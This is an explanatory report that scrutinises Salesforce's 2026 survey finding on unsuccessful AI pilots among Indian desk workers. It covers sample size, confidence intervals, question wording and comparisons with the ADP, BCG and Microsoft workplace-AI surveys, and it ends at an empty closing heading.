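# Salesforce's 2026 finding that 38% of Indian desk workers report an unsuccessful AI pilot

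## What did Salesforce ask, and what did it find?

In December 2025 and January 2026, the American software company Salesforce worked with the polling firm YouGov to survey desk workers in thirteen countries about how they use artificial intelligence and what they think of it. Salesforce has published the results of this survey, the Agentic Workplace Study, one country at a time. The Indian results, *India Leads in Workplace AI Adoption* (2026), came out on 30 July. Indian workers were the most likely to call AI part of their core workflow. They were also the most likely to report an unsuccessful AI pilot, with 38% saying their organisation had had one in the last year, compared with 28% across all the surveyed countries.

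An AI pilot is a limited trial that an organisation runs before deciding whether to adopt an AI tool widely. For example, a bank might give forty staff an assistant that drafts letters to customers, then decide after three months whether to buy it for everyone. In this survey, Salesforce counts a pilot as unsuccessful if the respondent judges that it did not work out, and gives no further criterion.

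Salesforce has a commercial interest in the subject. Customer Experience Dive, a trade news site, describes it as a vendor of customer relations management software, which businesses use to keep records of customers, sales and complaints. Salesforce also sells AI agents, called Agentforce, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps as well as answering questions. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* put Agentforce at around $1.2 billion a year in August 2026. At the end of its India findings, Salesforce advises employers to invest in "secure, trusted, and enterprise-ready AI agents", connect them to company data and fit them to particular roles. Salesforce sells products of this kind. A seller can run an honest survey, but it chooses which figures to publish and how to word them.

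### Whom YouGov questioned

The survey covered a little over 1,500 desk workers, whom Salesforce defines as people who consider their daily job mainly mental rather than manual or task-based. Respondents also needed at least minimal familiarity with AI, so the percentages do not represent all office staff or the whole Indian workforce.

The thirteen countries are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. India had only 120 respondents, so each Indian percentage has a wide margin of error. Salesforce does not give the other national sample sizes, but an even split of the 1,500 respondents would be about 115 per country, so India's sample size seems typical.

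YouGov draws its respondents from a standing panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys online. According to YouGov's *Our panel*, members earn points for each survey, with more for longer ones, and can exchange them for a reward once they have enough. YouGov's *Reality Report* (2026), which describes the firm's methods, says that YouGov recruits members through search engines, social media and affiliate sites. The firm then invites them to take "a survey" without letting them choose which one, and its software sends each person who accepts to the open project that most needs someone of that description.

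Assigning respondents by quota keeps out most of the enthusiasts and people with a grievance whom an open invitation to talk about AI at work would attract. It doesn't control who joins the panel in the first place, so YouGov also uses weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily so that the make-up of the sample matches a census or another official source. Salesforce describes its sample as "representative across job roles, industries, and business size". That list leaves out age, sex and region, and Salesforce doesn't give the benchmarks behind the claim.

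Salesforce also calls the survey "double-blind". Drive Research, a market-research firm, defines a blind survey as one that does not tell respondents who sponsored it. In a double-blind survey, the interviewers do not know the sponsor either, according to *Blind / Double-Blind / Triple-Blind*, a glossary entry from the research firm CMI. Salesforce does not explain how it uses the term, and an online questionnaire normally has no interviewer, so it probably means that respondents did not know Salesforce was the sponsor. If so, they had no reason to slant their answers for or against the company. Salesforce still chose which questions to ask and which answers to put in a headline.

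### A country that dropped out

Salesforce listed fourteen countries in the study until July. When its *U.S. Workers Are More Wary of AI Than Their Global Peers* (2026) first appeared on 28 May, the method note included Saudi Arabia, and the text put the Saudi share of AI sceptics at 15%, the lowest of any country in the study. Salesforce's June press release for Saudi Arabia, which survives as Mid-East.Info's *In the Kingdom's Year of AI* (2026), focused on that figure. Saudi Arabia was still on the list on 8 July, in Salesforce's *Singapore workers among world's least AI-sceptical, yet lowest in daily workplace adoption* (2026).

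It was gone by the India release. Salesforce also removed it from the American story, *U.S. Workers Are More Wary of AI Than Their Global Peers*. The revised text covers thirteen countries and doesn't note the change. The sample is still described as "over 1,500" workers.

None of these releases includes a Saudi figure for core-workflow use or for unsuccessful pilots. The omission matters a little for India, which ranks first on both measures among the other thirteen countries, because an outsider cannot tell where Saudi Arabia would have ranked.

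### The results for India

Salesforce's leading claim is that Indian workers are "45% more likely than the global average" to describe AI as part of their core workflow. The 45% is the relative difference between two shares, not the share of Indian workers who said this. The India release gives neither share. Salesforce's Singapore release, published three weeks earlier, puts the global average at 11%, and a chart in the American story puts India at 16%, which is 1.45 times the global average.

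Of the Indian respondents, 16% described AI as part of their core workflow, higher than the comparison figure of 11% but still a small minority.

Salesforce gives only a ratio for its leading claim, about core-workflow use. It gives plain percentages for its other comparisons between India and the global average, including 38% against 28% for unsuccessful pilots and 49% against 37% for AI sceptics. As ratios, those figures would make Indian workers 36% more likely than average to report an unsuccessful pilot and 32% more likely to be sceptics. Of the three gaps, the one in core-workflow use is the smallest in percentage points but the largest as a ratio, so giving it as a ratio makes it look larger beside the other two.

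A country's core-workflow share evidently also leaves out most people who use AI steadily at work. In the American story, Salesforce mentions over 500 workers who use AI as a "consistent or core part" of their work, which is about a third of the sample and three times the 11% who called it core.

The 49% is the share of Indian respondents who chose "skeptic" when the survey offered them that label and "advocate" to describe their attitude to AI. The 38% is a share of workers and does not directly measure the fraction of pilots that fail.

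Salesforce also asked why pilots had not worked out. Indian workers who reported an unsuccessful pilot most often complained that results lacked business context, meaning the company data, documents, rules and history a system needs to answer questions about that company. The next most common complaints were tools they could not tailor to their role, generic outputs, too little training and too many different tools.

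Salesforce concludes from this that India's workforce is rejecting "generic AI" rather than AI itself. Deepu Chacko, a Salesforce vice president, said in the release that India's AI story "is now about execution". Salesforce gives much the same advice in other countries, even where the figures differ. In Singapore, where there are few sceptics and little core use, it told employers to move past generic tools towards AI that is trusted, grounded in business context and built into daily work. Its advice to Saudi employers, who have the fewest sceptics of all, covered security, training and a better everyday experience. The Indian figures may well fit Salesforce's conclusion, but the company could have reached it without them.

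### The thirteen countries side by side

Salesforce has not put the national results in a table. The American story has two charts with a dot for each country but no numbers beside the dots. Readers can work out the values from the axis scales and the page's code, which gives each dot's position as a percentage of the length of each axis.

The chart of scepticism and adoption has a horizontal axis from 10% to 60%, so a dot at position X represents 10 + 0.5X per cent sceptics. Its vertical axis runs from 0% to 20%, so height Y represents a core-workflow share of 0.2Y per cent. India's dot is at 78 across and 80 up, which gives 49% sceptics and a core-workflow share of 16%. The chart of pilots has the same vertical axis, but its horizontal axis runs from 10% to 40%, so the share reporting an unsuccessful pilot is 10 + 0.3X per cent. India is at 93.33 across, which gives 38%.

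| Country | AI is part of core workflow (%) | Unsuccessful pilot (%) | AI sceptics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 16 | 38 | 49 |
| Italy | 15 | 13 | 31 |
| Japan | 14 | 34 | 20 |
| Germany | 13 | 29 | 32 |
| Mexico | 13 | 36 | 26 |
| Canada | 11 | 23 | 47 |
| Spain | 11 | 30 | 37 |
| Netherlands | 10 | 33 | 27 |
| Australia | 9 | 29 | 40 |
| France | 9 | 24 | 53 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 19 | 53 |
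| Singapore | 6 | 31 | 29 |
| United States | 4 | 26 | 53 |
| Global average | 11 | 28 | 37 |

These readings match every figure that Salesforce gave in its text for the thirteen countries: India's 38% and 49%, all three of Singapore's, the 53% who are sceptics in each of the United States, Britain and France, Mexico's 26%, and the three global averages. They also match its statement that American workers are 43% more likely than average to be sceptics, since 53 divided by 37 is 1.43.

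India narrowly ranks first on core-workflow use, one point ahead of Italy, and on unsuccessful pilots, two points ahead of Mexico. It ranks fourth on scepticism, behind the three countries at 53%.

In another headline, Salesforce mistakenly calls Singapore the "lowest in daily workplace adoption", but the table shows 6% for Singapore and 4% for the United States. Later in the same release, Salesforce more carefully describes Singapore as "among the lowest globally".

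Salesforce does not state how it weighted the countries in its global averages. A simple mean of the thirteen countries matches the published figures for core-workflow use (11%) and unsuccessful pilots (28%). For sceptics, the mean is 38%, one point above the published figure, but including Saudi Arabia's 15% lowers it to 37%. These calculations use rounded numbers, but they suggest that Salesforce worked out its averages while Saudi Arabia was still in the study and did not update them afterwards. They also suggest that India, despite its much larger population, counts for about as much in the global figure as Singapore does.

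Salesforce claimed that India had the highest share "across surveyed markets", and it referred to "an" unsuccessful pilot, which may have been one of several that an organisation had tried. The summary of Business Today's *India loves AI. So why are so many workplace AI pilots failing?* (2026), dated the next day, 31 July, used stronger wording. It said that India "leads the world" in workplace AI adoption and that 38% of employees say their organisation's AI pilot "failed".

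## What does it mean that 38% report an unsuccessful pilot?

The 38% is a share of workers, although the Business Today headline is about failing pilots. It can differ widely from the share of pilots that failed and the share of organisations that had a failure.

For example, a town of 10,000 desk workers could have ten large employers with 600 each and forty small firms with 100 each. Suppose every large employer ran twenty AI pilots last year and every small firm ran one. One pilot failed at each of six large employers, and the only pilot failed at two of the small firms. If all the workers know about their own employer's pilots and answer accurately, 3,800 (38%) will report an unsuccessful pilot. But only 8 of the 50 organisations (16%) had one, and 8 of the 240 pilots (3%) failed.

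The same 38% could also occur if every pilot failed. Suppose 38% of workers had an employer that ran a single pilot, and the rest had employers that ran none. If all of those pilots failed, the failure rate would be 100%, but the survey result would still be 38%.

### From workers to organisations

A survey of workers gives large employers more weight than small ones, because a company with 10,000 desk workers is about a hundred times as likely to have someone in the sample as a company with 100. This is true even though probably few of the 120 respondents share an employer, given India's size.

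Large employers also tend to run more pilots. *From Experiments to Impact*, a brief for heads of technology by the market-research firm IDC, reports an average of 37 AI pilots per firm, of which five reach production, meaning regular use. IDC's *Time to Make the AI Pivot* (2024) similarly found that during the early rush into generative AI, a typical enterprise launched dozens of small trials and put fewer than six into production. A worker at such a firm may well have heard of one trial that didn't work out, whatever happened to the rest.

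People can easily mistake a share of workers for a share of organisations. Gallup, the American polling firm, reported that 49% of US employees said in August 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI, then within a few lines restated this as 49% of US organisations.

### What counts as unsuccessful

Salesforce let respondents decide what counted as unsuccessful, and they may have used quite different standards. At the bank that gave forty staff a letter-drafting assistant, a clerk might call the pilot unsuccessful because the drafts needed rewriting, while the clerk's manager might call it a success because letters went out faster. The finance department might call it a failure because the licences cost more than the saved time was worth. Many people would also call a pilot unsuccessful if it showed good reason not to adopt the tool, even though pilots are meant to find that out.

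Some respondents may have been thinking of an AI tool rather than a pilot. In giving the reasons for failure in India, Salesforce described the respondents as workers "whose AI tools or pilots did not work out". A chart title in the American story also refers to an unsuccessful "AI Tool or Pilot". If the survey question was equally broad, a worker could have said yes because colleagues stopped using an AI subscription that had never been piloted.

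Other figures use more definite criteria for success. IDC (2025) found that 23% of AI applications in Asia and the Pacific had gone from a first trial into production. A Salesforce article about stalled pilots cites an MIT study's figure that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail to deliver a demonstrable return on investment. By that criterion, almost every organisation that ran a pilot would have had an unsuccessful one. The Indian respondents must have used a less strict criterion or not known how the pilots turned out, unless few of their employers ran pilots.

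### "In the last year" or "ever"?

Salesforce has also described the question's time frame in different ways. In its India release, it wrote that 38% of workers said their organisation had experienced an unsuccessful pilot "in the last year". In its American story, it wrote that the study asked respondents "whether they have ever experienced unsuccessful AI pilots". Its Singapore release also gives no time limit, referring only to workers "who have experienced" such pilots.

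These descriptions appear to refer to the same answers. The chart Salesforce published in May with the American story already showed 38% for India and a global average of 28%, the same figures as in the July release. So at least one of the descriptions must be inaccurate.

What the 38% means depends on whose experience the survey question covered and over what period. If the question was about the respondent's own experience at any time, someone who changed jobs in 2024 could say yes because of an unsuccessful pilot at their old employer. If it was about the organisation, a payroll clerk could say yes after hearing that the sales department had given up on a chatbot the clerk had never used.

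The time limit could make a large difference to the result. Suppose organisations have unsuccessful pilots at a steady rate, and respondents who heard "ever" thought back over three years. The chance of going three years without a failure would be 62%, so the chance of going one year without a failure would be the cube root of 0.62, or about 85%. The 38% figure would then correspond to only about 15% in any one year. An "ever" question would also tend to give higher figures in countries where employers started experimenting earlier.

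The questionnaire would settle what the 38% figure means, but Salesforce does not appear to have published it. The company released more detail about earlier surveys. YouGov's *C-suite perspectives on Generative AI (India)* (2024), prepared for Salesforce, covers 302 senior executives at businesses with at least 250 employees. It gives the exact survey dates and breaks the sample down by management role and technical background. YouGov's *ANZ C-suite perspectives on agentic AI* (2025) gives the same details for 487 executives in Australia and New Zealand. For the 2026 findings, Salesforce has published only press releases and news stories with a short method note.

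### More pilots, more failures

Even if everyone understood the question in the same way, India could have a higher figure simply because its employers try more things. Suppose that each pilot has the same probability f of failing, and that a firm runs k pilots whose results do not affect one another. Each pilot succeeds with probability 1 − f, so all k succeed with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

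1 − (1 − f)^k

If one pilot in ten fails, a firm with three pilots has a 27% chance of at least one failure, and a firm with five has a 41% chance.

The formula can also be solved for k, the number of pilots per firm. If p is the share of firms with at least one failure, then k = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f), where ln is the natural logarithm. Applying this to the survey figures requires assuming that every firm in a group runs the same number of pilots and that every worker knows the results. The table shows how many pilots per firm would then produce 28% and 38%. Fractional numbers of pilots are best read as rough averages.

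| Chance that a pilot fails | Pilots per firm to reach 28% | Pilots per firm to reach 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 2.1 |

In every row, the number of pilots needed to reach 38% is about 45% higher than the number needed to reach 28%. The ratio is the same in each row because the failure rate cancels out, leaving ln(0.62) / ln(0.72), or about 1.45. So if Indian employers ran about 45% more pilots than the average employer in the survey, that would produce the whole gap even if their pilots failed at the same rate as everyone else's.

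Salesforce also found Indian workers "45% more likely" than average to call AI part of their core workflow, but the matching figure is a coincidence. The workflow figure compares shares of workers, not numbers of pilots. Rounding alone also makes the match unreliable. If the unrounded shares were 37.5% and 28.5%, the gap would require 40% more pilots, while 38.5% and 27.5% would require 51% more.

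AI pilots in India could also fail more often. If firms everywhere ran four pilots each, failure rates of about 11% in India and 8% elsewhere would give the same two survey figures. Salesforce's results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody has published how many pilots the respondents' employers ran.

The assumption that pilots fail independently is also too simple. Pilots in one firm often share data, managers and an IT department, so they may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where all of a firm's pilots fail or none do, running more of them does not change the chance of at least one failure. Real firms are probably somewhere between independence and this extreme, so it would take more than 45% extra pilots to explain the gap.

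### The missing denominator

If no employer in a country ran an AI pilot, the country would get the best possible score on this measure, 0%. Italy's 13%, the lowest in the survey, could therefore mean that its pilots went well or that it had few of them.

To compare how pilots turned out, one would need to know how many respondents worked for organisations that had run at least one, and Salesforce has not published this. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of Indian respondents did, compared with 40% of respondents across all the surveyed countries. Among workers whose employers had run a pilot, the share reporting a failure would then be 38 / 60, or 63%, in India and 28 / 40, or 70%, overall, which would put India below average instead of above it.

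India could still rank above the overall average if only respondents whose employers ran pilots were counted. It would if these respondents made up the same share of the sample in India as overall. India would fall below the average only if its share were more than 1.36 times the overall share (38 divided by 28). For example, if half of all respondents had employers that ran pilots, the Indian share would have to be above 68%.

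There is some evidence about how common AI trials are in India. Free Press Journal's *Nearly Half Of Indian Enterprises Now Running Multiple GenAI Use Cases* (2025) covers a report by the consulting firm EY and the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association. They found that 47% of Indian enterprises had several uses of generative AI running and another 23% were at the pilot stage. Many of the 47% presumably ran pilots first, so 70% or more of enterprises may have run a trial. But this figure covers enterprises, not desk workers, and we would need the same figure for the other twelve countries to tell whether India is unusual.

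### Failures that workers don't hear about

The 38% could also be too low. Many pilots involve only a few people, and managers have little reason to announce a failure.

Many employees in the United States don't know whether their employer has adopted AI. When Gallup let them answer "don't know", 26% of staff who manage nobody chose it, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. In May 2025, when the question didn't offer that option, 44% said their organisation had implemented AI and 56% said it had not. In the last quarter of 2025, when the option was available, 38% said yes, 41% said no and 21% were unsure. The share saying yes was 6 points lower and the share saying no was 15 points lower. The comparison is rough because the surveys were months apart, but it suggests that people who don't know mostly guess "no" when they have to choose.

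Salesforce has not said whether its respondents could answer "don't know". If they could not, and they guessed in the same way, some who reported no unsuccessful pilot worked for organisations that had had one. Salesforce's respondents were all desk workers who had some familiarity with AI, so they were probably better informed than Gallup's, who included frontline staff. But an abandoned trial in another department is harder to notice than a tool the whole company uses.

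IDC's figure of 37 pilots per firm also suggests that 38% is an undercount, at least in large companies. If each pilot independently has a 10% chance of failing, a firm with 37 of them has a 98% chance of at least one failure. Nearly everyone at such firms should then be able to report an unsuccessful pilot, and those who don't would either not have heard of it or not see it as a failure.

India could be above average because its workers are more likely to know about their employers' unsuccessful pilots, whereas a general undercount would not explain the difference. Suppose that 70% of workers, in India and elsewhere, had an employer with an unsuccessful pilot. If 54% of those workers knew about it in India and 40% knew about it elsewhere, the survey would find 38% in India and 28% elsewhere.

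### Answers about the tools of 2025

The survey ended in January 2026, so "the last year" means roughly 2025, and "ever" would include earlier years. The India results came out in July 2026, so they describe tools that employers had tried at least six months earlier.

Workplace AI adoption has grown since then, at least in the United States. Kemp reported for Gallup in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that 47% of American employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI, up nine points from the end of 2025.

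If Salesforce repeated the survey now, better tools would not necessarily lower the 38%, because employers might also be running more pilots. A firm with five pilots that each have a 10% chance of failing has a 41% chance of at least one failure. If it doubled the number of pilots and halved each one's chance of failing, that figure would only fall to 40%.

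## How much can 120 respondents show?

In a sample of 120, each person accounts for 0.83 of a percentage point. The 38% of Indian respondents who reported an unsuccessful AI pilot are about 46 people. The 16% who reported core-workflow use are about 19, and the 49% who are sceptics are about 59. At the global averages, the same sample would have contained about 34, 13 and 44 people, respectively. India is therefore above the global averages by roughly 12 people on unsuccessful pilots, 6 on core-workflow use and 15 on scepticism.

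In a sample of 120, chance alone can move a result by several points. Suppose that 38% of the Indian desk workers YouGov could have questioned would report an unsuccessful pilot. A random sample of 120 would include about 46 of them on average, but one sample might include 41 and the next 52. Statisticians call this variation sampling error and measure its typical size by the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of respondents. Here it is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 120), or 4.4 points, which is about five people. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, or about 9 points either way. Because n is under the square root, halving the error takes four times as many respondents.

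### The interval around each figure

In practice YouGov had one sample and did not know the true share. The useful question is then which true shares are compatible with the result. The Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, includes every value of p for which the sample share p̂ lies within z standard errors of p. Solving that condition for p gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

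For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p̂ = 46/120, the formula gives 38.7% plus or minus 8.6 points, or 30.1% to 47.3%.

| India result | People out of 120 | 95% interval | Global average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful pilot, 38% | 46 | 30.1–47.3% | 28% (outside) |
| AI in core workflow, 16% | 19 | 10.4–23.4% | 11% (inside) |
| AI sceptic, 49% | 59 | 40.4–58.0% | 37% (outside) |

The pilot finding is better supported than Salesforce's leading claim, which is about core-workflow use. Finding 46 people with unsuccessful pilots among 120 respondents would be surprising if India's true share were the global 28%, while finding 19 who use AI in core workflows would not be surprising if the true share were the global 11%.

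The result for core use is borderline, though. The global average includes India, and the other twelve countries alone average about 10.3%, just below the bottom of India's interval. That average also has some sampling error. Indian workers may well use AI in their core workflow more than average, but 19 people are too few to establish that.

All three intervals are somewhat too narrow because weighting makes a sample behave like a smaller one. Salesforce has not published the weights. The interval for the pilot result would still exclude 28% unless weighting cut the effective sample to about 72 people or fewer.

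A sample this small can more easily show that India is above average than that it ranks first. Mexico (36%), Japan (34%), the Netherlands (33%) and Singapore (31%) all fall within India's confidence interval for unsuccessful pilots, and their own figures are uncertain too. If each country had 120 respondents, India would need to lead another country by about 12 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Its lead over Mexico amounts to about three respondents. If the two countries had identical true rates, samples of this size would still differ by at least that much about three times in four.

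On core use, India's lead over second-placed Italy would be a single respondent, 19 against 18.

### The highest of thirteen

An interval for India assumes that the country was chosen in advance. But Salesforce highlighted India's pilot figure because it was the highest of thirteen, and some country has to come top in any set of thirteen samples.

A fair test therefore asks how often the top country would look as extreme as India if all thirteen were really the same. Assume that every country has a true rate of 28%, that each has 120 respondents, and that the samples are random and independent. The exact binomial formula adds up the probabilities of every count from 46 to 120:

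P(46 or more) = Σ C(120, k) × 0.28^k × 0.72^(120 − k), for k from 46 to 120

Here C(120, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 120. The sum is 0.0091, so a given country would have less than a 1% chance of reaching India's figure. The chance that at least one of the thirteen countries would reach it is 1 − (1 − 0.0091)^13, or about 11%. If the Indian count was 45, which also rounds to 38%, that chance rises to 18%.

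For core use, the same assumptions with a true rate of 11% give each country a 6.6% chance of reaching 19 people. The chance that at least one of thirteen reaches it is 1 − 0.934^13, or 59%. So a survey of thirteen identical countries would more often than not produce a "leader" at least as far ahead of the average as India. Counting Saudi Arabia, which YouGov also surveyed, raises this chance slightly, to 62%, and the earlier one to 12%.

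The thirteen countries probably differ. A chi-squared test compares the spread of their results with what sampling error alone would produce. With 120 respondents in each country, chance would produce differences as large as those for unsuccessful pilots less than once in a thousand times, though much of that result comes from Italy's low 13%. For core use, which ranges from 4% to 16%, chance would produce a spread as wide about one time in ten.

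The highest figure in a comparison also tends to be too high, because the country at the top usually got there partly through sampling error. Statisticians correct for this by moving each country's result towards the average, and they move it further when sampling error could explain more of the variance between countries. For unsuccessful pilots, it accounts for about a third of that variance, so India's best estimate moves a third of the way to the average, from 38% to about 35%. For core use, it accounts for nearly two thirds, and India's estimate falls from 16% to about 13%.

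### A small sample, openly stated

Salesforce disclosed the size of the Indian sample, so outsiders can calculate these intervals. A sample of 120 can also be enough to detect a large difference, and it probably was for pilots.

Larger samples were available. NDTV's *Yougov Survey* page lists a study of AI at work by YouGov and the training company Udemy that surveyed 1,126 Indian workers. Salesforce (2026) used YouGov to survey 4,062 people in four South-East Asian countries in February and March 2026. YouGov's *India National Omnibus*, which surveys Indian adults in general, has a minimum sample of 500. At that size, a question with up to ten answers costs 15,000 rupees, plus an entry fee of 5,000. Desk workers would cost more to find, but surveying 500 of them would cut the margin of error on the 38% from about 9 points to about 4.

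### Errors outside the interval

All these calculations assume a random sample, in which every Indian desk worker has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on its survey of nearly 30,000 people in India describes such a design. YouGov's panel is opt-in, meaning its members volunteered.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the professional body for US pollsters, considers it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for such a sample, as Langer noted in *Opt-in Online Research* (2026). Many researchers calculate one anyway. The intervals for India are best read as the minimum uncertainty in the figures.

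Some people on opt-in panels click through surveys for the reward. For the Pew Research Center, Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 American respondents four trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly no, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station. About 18% said yes to at least one. On fifteen ordinary yes/no questions, 7% said yes to ten or more, which almost nobody answering truthfully would do. Removing the people who failed the trap questions cut that 7% to 1%.

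If Salesforce asked about pilots as a yes/no question, people who tend to say yes to any question would inflate the 38%. If the true rate were 28% everywhere, explaining the whole gap this way would require about 14% of the Indian sample, or 17 people, to say yes regardless, and nobody elsewhere to do so. That seems unlikely. But five such people would be enough to make the gap statistically doubtful. Without them, 41 of 115 respondents would have reported an unsuccessful pilot, and the interval around that share includes 28%.

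YouGov has evidence that its panel is cleaner than most. A comparison of twelve panel providers in November 2025, just before the Salesforce survey, put YouGov's fraud rate at 0.6%, against an industry average of up to 16%. But YouGov ran the comparison itself, and a low fraud rate doesn't rule out careless answers, which are a broader problem.

A 2024 YouGov survey for the Bible Society, a British charity, seemed to show that monthly churchgoing had risen from 8% to 12% since 2018, but the report was later withdrawn because of fraudulent responses. YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* reports that a later check with better tools found fraudulent respondents in the groups the study had emphasised. The firm told Research Live, in *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, that fraud does more damage in hard-to-reach groups because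 they have fewer genuine respondents. YouGov had the better tools by 2026, but Salesforce has not said which checks it applied to the Indian sample.

### Which Indians answered

Salesforce calls its sample representative by job role, industry and business size. These are sensible characteristics to balance in a workplace survey, since a sample full of software engineers at large firms would give a very different picture from one that included accountants at small firms. But with 120 people, each category has few respondents. Six industries of equal size, for example, would have 20 each.

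Salesforce does not mention language. YouGov carried out the 2026 fieldwork for an international study of news habits by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The institute warns in its *Methodology* that the Indian data represent younger English speakers rather than the nation, because an online survey could not reach a representative sample of other groups. It puts internet access in India at 70%, compared with over 95% in much of northern and western Europe. Indian respondents could choose Hindi, but the vast majority took the survey in English.

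This matters less for desk workers, who are more likely than other Indians to be online and to use English at work. Location could matter more. In its *India Regional Omnibus*, YouGov sells separate samples for the ten biggest cities and for three further tiers of cities, but Salesforce does not say how many of its 120 respondents came from each. If most lived in the biggest cities, where many large technology firms and banks have their offices, they probably saw more AI pilots than desk workers elsewhere, and the 38% would be too high for Indian desk workers as a whole.

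Age and sex could also skew the result. GMO Research, another research company, has an Indian panel that is 65% male, and 70% of its members are in their twenties or thirties. In the census figures it cites, those shares are 51% and 46% of the population. YouGov's panel may be better balanced, and desk workers are younger than the population anyway.

Requiring respondents to have some familiarity with AI probably also pushes the figure up. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports an American survey from May 2025 in which 163 of 1,503 people, or 11%, were not at all familiar with generative AI or had first heard of it during the survey. If the Salesforce screen removed the same proportion of Indian desk workers, and none of them knew of an unsuccessful pilot, the share among all Indian desk workers would be 34% rather than 38%. The proportion unfamiliar with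 AI was probably lower among office staff by the end of 2025. The screen could also distort the comparison between countries if it removed a larger share of people in some than in others, but Salesforce has not published how many it turned away.

Finally, people in different countries may answer the same question differently even when their experience is the same. Some are more inclined to say yes, and some are more reluctant to call their employer's project unsuccessful. Translation can add to this if the local word for "unsuccessful" is harsher or milder than the English one. These differences could raise India's figure, or lower Italy's, even if the pilots did not differ. Surveying 12,000 Indian workers instead of 120 would narrow the interval but would not reduce this error.

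## Does India lead the world in using AI at work?

Nineteen people are too few to show that India leads thirteen countries on core-workflow use, let alone the world. However, three other organisations surveyed many more Indian workers in multi-country studies published in 2026, and all three put India at or near the top. The surveys measured different things, and their figures for India range from 32% to 96%.

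### Three larger surveys

The survey covering the most countries was by ADP, an American payroll company, whose research arm questioned more than 39,000 working adults in 36 markets between 21 July and 4 August 2025. According to ADP's *India Emerges as a Global Leader in Workplace AI Adoption* (2026), 41% of Indian employees used AI nearly every day and 80% used it at least several times a week. Across all 36 markets, the figures were 20% and about half. ADP published these results in May, but they are often dated to July because of news stories such as IANS's *4 in 5 Indian employees use AI weekly, highest in the world* (2026).

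India came first on both measures, but its lead on daily use was small. Nigeria had 39% and Vietnam 36%. If ADP's respondents were split evenly, each market would have about 1,080, and a gap would need to be about 4 points to be statistically significant. India is therefore roughly tied with Nigeria. It is well ahead of China, where 26% used AI daily and 73% several times a week, according to ADP's *AI Usage Among Chinese Workers Significantly Exceeds the Global Average* (2026).

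ADP's breakdown of the Indian results helps to rule out the possibility that the high figure comes from surveying too many employees of large companies or too many young workers. In India, 54% of employees at companies with 1,000 or more staff used AI nearly every day, compared with 32% at companies with fewer than 250. But even that 32% is well above the 20% for all markets and all company sizes. Age made less difference than company size. Among Indians under 40, the share was 43%, only two points above the figure for all ages.

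The highest figure comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Business Standard's *India tops APAC in AI use at work* (2026) reports that 96% of Indian employees use AI daily or two to three times a week, compared with 85% across nine Asia-Pacific markets. The Indian sample had 882 people.

BCG had already published a figure of 95% in June, in the slides for *AI at Work* (2026), its survey of 11,749 white-collar workers in fourteen markets. The two figures come from the same interviews, so they are not independent confirmations. According to BCG's Thai press release, published by newswit as *BCG เผยพนักงานไทย 81% ใช้ AI เป็นประจำ* (2026), the regional report took its Indian, Japanese and Australian data from the June survey. The 95% covers only Indian employees who don't manage anyone, while the 96% also includes managers and leaders. None of the fourteen national samples in June had exactly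 882 people, so BCG probably dropped some Indian respondents before the second analysis.

BCG surveyed a group likely to report high AI use. About two-thirds of its respondents were managers or leaders, who use AI more than other staff, and the company sizes it lists start at $100 million in annual revenue. This is true in every market, so it helps explain why reported use is high more than why India leads. Among non-managers, India's figure was 95%, against an average of 74%. The Middle East, which for BCG means the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar, came second with 93%. If each market supplied about 300 non-managers, that two-point gap is well within sampling error.

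India also came first a year earlier. BCG (2025) surveyed more than 10,600 workers in eleven countries, including 1,031 in India according to BCG's slides, and found regular use of 92% in India and 87% in the Middle East. The two surveys used separate interviews, so this result counts as a second test, though BCG ran both in much the same way.

For its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), Microsoft surveyed 20,000 workers and sorted them by how they use AI. The most advanced group, which Microsoft calls "Frontier Professionals," give AI work with several steps, then direct and check what it produces. Business Today's *Who is the 'Frontier Professional'?* (2026) reports that 32% of Indian AI users qualify, twice the global share of 16% and the highest share among the ten countries in the study.

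The percentages are shares of AI users, not of all workers. The Letter Two (2026), a technology news site, describes all 20,000 respondents as AI users and lists their countries as the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, Italy, India, Germany, France, Brazil and Australia. State of AI's *Microsoft Work Trend Index 2026*, a summary of the report, describes the sample as 2,000 full-time knowledge workers in each country, surveyed between February and April 2026.

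Leaving out non-users probably makes India's lead look smaller than it is. If BCG's rates of AI use among non-managers also held for workers in Microsoft's countries, Frontier Professionals would be 30% of Indian knowledge workers (32% of 95%) and 12% of knowledge workers overall (16% of 74%). The ratio of India's share to the overall share would rise from 2 to about 2.5. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys that cover different countries, but the direction is likely to be right wherever AI use is more common than average.

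However, India's share is the largest only among the ten markets, not among all those Microsoft has reported on. In a June release about Indonesia, which is not one of the ten, Microsoft (2026) put the share there at 33%. That is one point from India's share, which amounts to a tie.

In an earlier Salesforce survey, 83% of Indian respondents called their workplace ready for AI. This is weak evidence of use, because workers can consider an office ready for AI before it has bought any, or use a chatbot every day in an office that has made no preparations. Respondents may also have overrated their workplaces' readiness, since only 42% of Indian employees told BCG that their AI training was sufficient.

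### How 16% and 96% can both be true

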